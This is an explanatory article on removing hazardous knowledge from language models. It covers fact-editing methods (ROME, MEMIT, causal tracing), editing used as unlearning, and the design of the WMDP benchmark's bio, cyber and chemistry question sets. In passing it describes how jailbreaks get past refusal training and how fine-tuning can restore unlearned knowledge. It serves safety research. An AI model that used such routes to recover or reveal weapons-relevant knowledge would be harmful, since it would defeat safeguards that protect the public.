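# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models: the WMDP benchmark, representation misdirection and their debt to fact editing

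## How language models hold knowledge, and why people want to change it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to use it to prevent the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They alter a model that can answer questions about enhancing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network so that it no longer can, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, measures how much of this knowledge a model has. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in the same 2024 paper, is a method for lowering that score. Both followed several years of work on a smaller problem, fact editing, in which researchers rewrite single facts inside a model.

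### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", in which "Needle" is split into two tokens, "Need" and "le". GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model the paper studies, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word.

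Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, so the vector at "of" can carry information about a name that ended five tokens earlier. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, works on each token's vector separately.

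Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream for all the later ones, unless one of them cancels it out, so a disturbance at an early layer can spoil everything downstream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

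The vectors $h$ are activations, also called hidden states or representations. A model computes them afresh for every prompt. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that do the computing. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Knowledge that lasts between prompts must therefore be stored in the weights, but it has an effect only through the activations that a particular prompt produces. A fact editor computes a change to the weights that changes one answer. RMU also changes the weights, but it does so to make the activations produced by hazardous text useless. Among other things, it changes their norm, which is the length of a vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

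Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a stretch of text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$, *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual one:

$$\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $p$ is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of $y$ one after another. With natural logarithms, the loss for "Seattle" is 0.08 at a probability of 0.923 and would be 6.9 at a probability of 0.001. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already been through its main training, with far less text and at far less cost. Researchers can also write a loss that falls when the model gets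 worse at something, and many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with a loss of this sort.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

If "Seattle" is somewhere in the weights, the usual answer is that it is in the MLP layers. That answer owes a good deal to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They started from the observation that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters ($8d^2$ per layer for vectors of $d$ entries, against $4d^2$ for attention) and that hardly anyone had asked what they were for. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer is two matrices with a simple function between them:

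$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ is a key. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the incoming vector $x$ points in roughly the same direction as the key. The function $f$ typically turns negative products into zero, so a key that does not match $x$ contributes nothing. Each key has a corresponding value $v_i$ in the matrix $V$, and the layer's output is the sum of these values, each weighted by how well its key matches $x$.

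In a simplified account of the Space Needle example, attention has brought information from "Space" and "Need" into the vector at "le" by the middle layers, so that vector represents the tower and not just any needle. Some keys match the vector, and their values add an association with Seattle, among other things, to the residual stream. Attention in later layers copies this association to the final token, "of", where it raises the probability of "Seattle".

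The evidence from Geva and colleagues was about recurring patterns in text, a more modest subject than facts about towers and cities. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer, and sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that matched it most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. For example, a key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Patterns of wording dominated the lower layers, and topics were more common in the upper ones.

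The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction about the next word and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the one that followed in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. In the lower ten layers they almost never matched, possibly because vectors there do not yet encode information in the same way as the output.

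They also found that a layer's prediction usually combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single memory in it. A fact about Seattle is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single neuron. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole value matrix as one linear memory, in which a key is a pattern across all the neurons. Their editing method, ROME, is based on this view.

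More recent work on storage capacity supports this view. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that MLP layers store facts as key-value mappings, but note that accounts that place facts in individual neurons allow for too little storage, since real language models store facts at about the best rate that information theory permits. In their construction, the number of facts that fit into $W$ weights grows in proportion to $W/\log W$. It reaches this capacity by superimposing facts on the same weights, so looking up one fact brings some interference from the others, which they call cross-talk. If real models work similarly, the weights that store facts about the Space Needle also store many other things, and removing one piece of knowledge risks damaging others.

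### Correcting a fact and deleting a record

People had two separate reasons for wanting to change the knowledge in a trained model. The first was that models contain errors and facts that have gone out of date. Retraining a large model to fix one answer is very expensive, and plain fine-tuning on the correction tends to damage other knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of editing to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, who defined the task as correcting a model's mistake on a specific example while preserving its behaviour elsewhere. For language models, a fact is usually represented as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and the edit replaces the object. ROME and its successor MEMIT, both from 2022, do this by changing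 MLP weights. Success is easy to define because the new answer is always known in advance.

The other reason, privacy, is older. In 2015 Cao and Yang gave the field its name in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their test cases were a recommender system, a spam filter and two malware detectors, not language models. They argued that users who delete their data also want its influence removed from any model trained on it, and companies had legal reasons to comply. Under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court, Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Security was another motive, because an attacker might have slipped false examples into a malware detector's training data, and their influence must be removed to make the detector secure again. They also gave the example of a colleague who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched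 for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept appearing on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search.

The obvious remedy is to delete the records and retrain from scratch, which took more than a day for one of the malware detectors. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. Subtracting a record from the sums and updating the model took less than a second. Nobody can reduce a transformer's training to a few sums like that, but organisations still faced legal pressure to delete data. In 2020 cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* asked what an organisation should do with deep learning models, which memorise some of their training data, when users exercise their right to deletion under European data-protection law.

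Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. Perfect unlearning would give a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. For large language models, retraining one just for comparison is impractical. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a looser goal, that the model should lose the content of the forget set and keep everything else. The full retain set is usually unavailable too, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) approximates it with harmless texts close in subject to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia articles.

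The meaning of "forget set" has also changed. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular data from removing a capability. An earlier project attempted the second when it tried to stop a model producing Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. No one can list every training document that taught a model about Harry Potter, let alone virology. When the target is a capability, the forget set is therefore a sample of what should go, and the retain set is a sample of what should stay. The boundary between the two depends on how the training generalises.

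### Why misuse gave unlearning a new purpose

The argument for removing virology from a chatbot comes from the weakness of the alternatives, not from privacy law alone. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described refusal training, which is fine-tuning that makes a model decline to answer, as the main safeguard against harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal and produce the answer. Developers could filter hazardous material out of the training data, but someone can put it back by fine-tuning. Unlearning might produce a model that has no useful hazardous knowledge to reveal even when a jailbreak succeeds.

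A serious objection to removing hazardous knowledge is that a model may rebuild a capability by combining harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, and they regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable records. The objection holds even for a method that deletes its target perfectly, and it presumably gets stronger as models get better at reasoning. Much of the hazardous knowledge is also dual-use, because defenders need to understand an attack about as well as attackers do.

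How much unlearning can achieve depends heavily on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model through an interface keeps the weights and activations to itself. Users send and receive text, perhaps with some token probabilities, and customers may be able to fine-tune a copy on the company's servers. The company can apply unlearning after any such fine-tuning, as the last step before serving the model, so Li and colleagues don't try to defend against fine-tuning that follows unlearning. The company can also keep the unaltered model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, which reduces the dual-use problem.

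A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control how others change it. Anyone can download the model, inspect its activations and fine-tune it, and Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning restored unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not prevent relearning in open models and claim only that it makes such a model harder to misuse as downloaded. Yet unlearning would be most useful for open models, because the operator of a served model can also filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model, none of which is possible once the weights are public. For a served model, it may be enough to stop any prompt from retrieving the knowledge, but an open model must no longer contain it.

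## Fact editing: finding a stored fact and rewriting it

Fact editors work on triples $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the edit request specifies a new object $o^*$. For example, an edit might change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris.

The triple makes editing easy to automate and to score, but it covers only a small part of what a model knows. It also has a direction, so Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, lists what lies outside the format: procedural, mathematical and linguistic knowledge, and reasoning about space and time. Procedures are the most serious omission for anyone worried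 about misuse. Knowing how to grow a virus means knowing a series of steps, the reasons for them and what to do when one fails, and there is no single object to swap for another. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of knowledge that doesn't fit in a triple, a question about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, which takes a paragraph of connected claims to answer well.

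### Finding the fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in individual neurons in the MLP layers of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each neuron, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across most phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. This number partly reflects their method, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons do affect recall, but setting them to zero should have lowered the probability much more if they held the whole fact.

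Meng and colleagues worked with whole activation vectors instead. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's view of the subject and then looks for the activations that can repair the answer. It takes three runs, shown here with the numbers that Hase and colleagues give for the Space Needle in GPT-J:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the experimenter saves the activation at every token and layer. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
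2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the subject stays noised, but at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$ the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved clean copy, $v_{(t,\ell)}$. The later layers carry on from there.

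The tracing effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{Tracing effect} = p_\theta(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p_\theta(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Suppose that restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5. The effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the 0.922 that the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects that roughly maps where the model holds information about the answer during the computation.

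Meng and colleagues drew such maps for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noised run. Two areas of the grid stood out: the last token of the prompt in the last layers, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising, because the model produces its answer from there, but the second was a new finding. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

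They then tested the MLP and attention parts of each layer separately. Restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, so they restored runs of about ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an activation while freezing the MLP outputs at that token in their noised state. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, whereas restoring a later one worked about as well as before. Freezing attention had no comparable effect. These results support the account of recall in which middle MLP layers supply the fact and later attention passes it on.

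That is an average picture, and individual facts depart from it. For "Windows Media Player", the first word was decisive, not the last. Tracing also measures activations, and a vector that carries "Seattle" does not reveal which weights put it there. Meng and colleagues built their editor partly to test this last step: if the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. (Whether tracing a particular fact shows where best to edit it is another matter, and Hase and colleagues found that it does not.)

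### ROME: one new fact in one matrix

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one matrix in one layer, the MLP's down-projection $W$, also called the value matrix. This matrix turns the layer's neuron activations, called the key $k$, into the output, or value, $v = Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs the key $k_*$ that the layer computes for the Space Needle, a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and a new matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

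The key comes from observation. Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, recorded the neuron activations at its last token and averaged them. The value comes from gradient descent, though on a vector and not on the weights. Starting from the layer's output at the last subject token, they searched for a replacement $z$ that minimises

$$-\log p(o^* \mid \text{prompt}, z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{“}s\text{ is a”}, z)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \text{“}s\text{ is a”})\big)$$

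with the first term averaged over the random texts. That term rewards the new answer. The second measures how far predictions after "The Space Needle is a" have drifted from the original model's, and keeps the tower a tower while it moves to France.

What remains is linear algebra. Let the columns of $K$ be all the keys that the layer already serves, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training left $W$ at the least-squares solution for these pairs, which means

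$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The new matrix should disturb the old pairs as little as possible while storing the new one exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Introducing a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore

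$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Substituting the first formula into the constraint gives the second. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The column points from the old output to the wanted one. The row determines which other keys' values change, and a key $k$ keeps its value exactly only if $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k = 0$. Nobody has the list of keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

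A toy layer with two neurons and two outputs shows the trade-off. Let the first output count as evidence for Seattle and the second as evidence for Paris. The layer already serves two other Seattle landmarks, A with key $(2,0)$ and B with key $(0,1)$, and the Space Needle has key $k_* = (1,1)$. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

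the layer outputs $(5,0)$ for the Space Needle, $(8,0)$ for A and $(1,0)$ for B, so Seattle wins each time. The edit asks for $v_* = (0,5)$. Here $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac14, 1)$, its product with $k_*$ is $\tfrac54$, and $\Lambda = (-5,5)/\tfrac54 = (-4,4)$. So

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

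The Space Needle now gives $(0,5)$, as intended. Landmark A gives $(6,2)$ and is still placed in Seattle, but B gives $(-3,4)$ and is now placed in Paris. Without $C$ in the formula, the edit would have moved both landmarks to Paris. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so there is far more room for keys that barely overlap, but the formula only preserves old facts as well as it can and doesn't guarantee that any particular one will survive.

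This procedure uses tracing only to choose the layer. In practice, people choose it once per model or reuse an existing choice. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, takes the layer from a software library's default setting and does no tracing.

### Three tests of an edit

Landmark B shows why an edit must do more than produce the new answer. Researchers usually require three properties of an edit, which Mazzia and colleagues call reliability, generality and locality. Hase and colleagues score each from 0 to 1, writing $\theta$ for the weights before the edit and $\theta^*$ for the weights after.

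The rewrite score asks how far the edit raised the probability of the new object on the original prompt, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\theta^*}(o^* \mid s, r) - p_{\theta}(o^* \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{\theta}(o^* \mid s, r)}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt, such as "is situated in" for "is located in". A low paraphrase score suggests that the edit changed the model's response to the original wording but not the underlying fact.

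For the neighbourhood score, the subject changes to a similar one, $s'$, that shares the original true answer. If the edit concerned Paris being in France, the test might ask about Marseille. Here the new object should gain nothing:

$$1 - \frac{\lvert p_{\theta^*}(o^* \mid s', r) - p_{\theta}(o^* \mid s', r)\rvert}{0.5 + \lvert p_{\theta}(o^* \mid s', r) - 0.5\rvert}$$

The denominator is the largest change possible from the starting probability, so a score of 1 means no change at all.

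Meng and colleagues used a coarser version in their experiments, counting how often the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one, or the reverse for neighbours. They also built the standard test set, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Its edits are deliberately false, because a model may already give a true correction some probability, which would inflate the editor's score. On 7,500 of these records in GPT-2 XL, each edited separately, ROME scored 100.0% on the original prompt, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours, close to the unedited model's 78.1% on neighbours. Plain fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100.0% on the original prompt but fell to 40.4% on neighbours.

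One of their examples illustrates the difference. They used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and named the surgeon Joseph Lister as a collaborator. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as the unedited model wrongly had. Two rival editing methods, given the same edit, also made Millikan a medical scientist. An edit supplies only one association, so the model made up the vaccine and the collaboration.

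### MEMIT: thousands of facts across several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits degrade the model. On GPT-J it worked well for ten edits in a row and began to fail at 32. MEMIT treats memory the same way but inserts many facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main change in the objective is that storing the new facts is no longer a hard constraint. MEMIT minimizes the sum of squared errors on new and old facts together, so it can accept more error on one to reduce error on the other.

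With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the new values as columns of $M_1$, the solution is again a formula:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

$W_0$ is the old matrix, $\Delta$ is the change to it, and $R$ is the difference between the desired outputs and the layer's current outputs. $C_0$, which plays the role of $C$ in ROME, is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over sample text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ preserves old facts better but makes the new ones less accurately stored.

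MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, on the idea that several small changes do less harm than one large one. Tracing in GPT-J pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8, and since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, each can supply part of a change. For every fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream's value after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, with layer 3 covering a sixth of the distance to that target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. After each step it recomputes the activations, because an edit at layer 3 changes the keys that layer 4 receives.

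At 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report these results, where the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three:

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

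ROME scored at chance when choosing between the old object and the new. Fine-tuning scored respectably, but the model's writing had collapsed into repetition. MEMIT lost about ten points on neighbours but kept its fluency, and it scored 82.0 overall on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Its advantage depends partly on receiving all the facts in one batch. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested it with one fact at a time, its neighbourhood score fell steadily, although it lost far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did.

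Someone has to write down each of the ten thousand facts in advance, with a subject that the method can find. Deng and colleagues tested how much the subject matters by applying the edit at the last token of the question instead. ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy fell about as much. A long passage about many people and events may have no single token at which to apply the edit.

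Their own method, UnKE, uses neither the subject nor a closed-form solution. It computes a target activation at the question's last token that will lead the later layers to produce the whole desired passage. It then trains all the weights of one early layer, including attention, until the layer produces that activation. Further terms in the loss keep activations on sampled ordinary text near their original values. This is fine-tuning toward an internal target, and it no longer has to assume that the knowledge is stored in any particular MLP layer.

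### From rewriting to deleting

An editor that can replace "Seattle" with "Paris" can presumably also erase the fact, but erasure needs a definition. For relations that involve personal information, such as place of birth, Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that recurred most often across the relation's facts and set the corresponding value vectors to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly doubled for places of birth and rose by 1% for other relations. Erasing work locations raised it by 141% for that relation and 10% for others. However, a model can predict a fact less well without having forgotten it. Hase and colleagues defined erasure by the model's output, as minimising the probability of the true object, $p_\theta(o \mid s, r)$, without specifying what the model should answer instead.

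A model edited to remove a fact still has to give some answer when asked about it, usually a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the creators of WMDP) treats unlearning as an edit whose new answer is some version of "I don't know". Any editing method can then be used for unlearning by changing only the target answer. This changes the model's answer to the question but doesn't ensure that the fact is deleted. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) found that facts deleted by editing could often still be recovered.

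Li and colleagues compared five editors with four unlearning methods. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to directions that should not affect old keys, and GRACE and WISE, which store their edits in an added memory. The simplest unlearning baseline, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference also keeps the loss low on a retain set, while a third method, labelled KL, instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The fourth, labelled DPO, trains the model to give "I don't know" answers while still answering retained questions normally.

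They used two kinds of knowledge. One was a set of 217 questions about authors and world facts, which the models had learned in their main training. The other was 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, which the researchers first taught the models by fine-tuning. The measure was ROUGE-1 recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A good method brings it near 0 on the forget set and leaves it high on the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B scored 0.82 on the world facts and 1.0 on the contracts. With 40 questions to forget, it scored as follows:

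| Method | World facts: forget | World facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| KL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
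| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On world facts, AlphaEdit has the best balance in the table. It also held up best of the usable methods when the researchers reworded the questions. Its forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The editing methods also don't need a retain set, unlike gradient difference. Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline for unlearning, especially for knowledge from the main training. That seems fair for AlphaEdit on these questions, but their claim that WISE and AlphaEdit do well in every setting is harder to accept. On another model, Mistral-7B, WISE cut the retain score for world facts to 0.13, and on the contracts AlphaEdit badly damaged Llama2-7B.

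The failures get worse as the forget set grows. With 20 world facts to forget, ROME and MEMIT cut Llama2-7B's retain score to 0.27 and 0.21. With 40, as the table shows, the model could answer almost nothing. On the contracts, AlphaEdit left a retain score of 0.25 after 20 questions and 0.01 after 40. Several unlearning baselines also failed there. DPO's score, for example, fell from 0.86 to 0.01, though gradient difference stayed at 0.80.

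MEMIT's failure at 40 refusals is odd, given that it could handle 10,000 false facts. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the accumulated change to the weights. Their set-up may have contributed, since they estimated MEMIT's statistics on old keys from a reduced sample to save computing. The task also differs from CounterFact, where the model has to produce a short new object after a named subject. Here, dozens of unrelated questions must all lead to a whole sentence of refusal, and an edit that pushes so many keys towards the same output may easily push the other keys there too.

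Their proposed repair uses that shared answer by joining several questions into one long query and editing it once, with a single refusal as the target. With 80 questions merged in groups of five, ROME and MEMIT needed only 16 edits and recovered almost completely. The combined score adds the retain result to 1 minus the forget result, so a perfect model gets 2 and a ruined one gets 1. ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit and 1.60 for gradient difference. Longer merged queries worked less well, and someone still had to write all 80 questions beforehand.

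## From single facts to a hazardous domain: the WMDP benchmark

Merging questions reduces the number of edits, but someone still has to know in advance what the model should forget. For dangerous virology, nobody can list everything that should go. Li and colleagues (the group that built WMDP, not the one that compared editors with unlearning methods) wanted to remove knowledge that would help a malicious person develop a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Much of this knowledge is procedural and doesn't fit into triples. A list of the facts that do fit would have no natural end, and a list complete enough to use for editing would be dangerous to own because it would amount to a manual.

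### Three levels of danger

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of danger. The lowest is general biology and computer security, roughly the content of introductory courses, and a model should keep as much of it as possible. The highest is knowledge that contributes directly to a bioweapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The middle level includes subjects such as expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding weaknesses in software, and all of WMDP's questions are meant to come from it. Li and colleagues plan to measure and remove the middle level and rely on the highest level disappearing with it, so that nobody has to publish the most dangerous material to remove it.

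The word "proxy" in the benchmark's name refers to this reliance. Some questions cover precursors of the dangerous knowledge. Research on enhancing existing pathogens, for instance, comes before the development of new ones, so a model that knows nothing about enhancement should know little about developing new pathogens. Other questions cover neighbours of the dangerous knowledge. In chemistry topics such as procurement, the danger of questions varies widely, and the question writers stayed near the boundary of what they were willing to publish. A third group covers components. A cyberweapon combines several parts, and a model that doesn't know them will struggle to explain the whole weapon. Since defenders need some of the same parts, the writers concentrated on those with mainly offensive uses.

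These relations differ in strength. The precursor relation is the strongest, because a model that has lost a precursor would have to reconstruct it before going further. The component relation is weaker because, as Barez and colleagues argue, a model can rebuild a capability from harmless parts it was allowed to keep. The neighbour relation looks weakest, at least in theory, because ignorance of one procedure doesn't imply ignorance of a more dangerous one. The two will disappear together only if forgetting spreads across the whole topic. The benchmark therefore needs an unlearning method whose effects spread to more dangerous knowledge but not to general biology.

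### Making the test

AI developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities, but privately, largely by hand and for a few specific routes to harm. Li and colleagues objected that outside researchers couldn't use private tests to develop safeguards, and that a model that couldn't help with the tested routes might still help with others. They wanted a broader, public test that any researcher could run automatically, so they chose four-option multiple-choice questions.

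Academics and technical consultants in each field first wrote threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a language model could help. The biology model runs from the idea for an attack, through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, to release. It concentrates on agents that could cause a pandemic, since the team expected most of the new risk to come from advances in bioengineering. The questions about release cover only public information about past weapons programmes and terrorism. The cybersecurity model has four stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and what an intruder does afterwards. The chemistry model runs from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon and avoiding detection.

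The questions are spread unevenly over these stages:

| Part | Questions | Categories include |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233), dual-use virology (228), viral vector research (228) |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery (1,242), exploitation (272), background knowledge (271) |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge (127), synthesis (78), deployment (65) |

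More than three-fifths of the cybersecurity questions concern weaponisation and the discovery of vulnerabilities, and only 20 concern reconnaissance. Li and colleagues explain that finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it is often the hardest part of an attack and can take experts years, but once someone has packaged the result, people with much less skill can use it.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Experts also used their own judgment of the risks to flag questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those sections. Outside lawyers then helped assess the dataset against US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods. The whole effort cost more than $200,000, or over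 $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release.

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only to measure knowledge. They did not try to remove that knowledge from models, because they were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the damage to a model's general abilities. Unlearning results on WMDP therefore usually cover only biology and cybersecurity.

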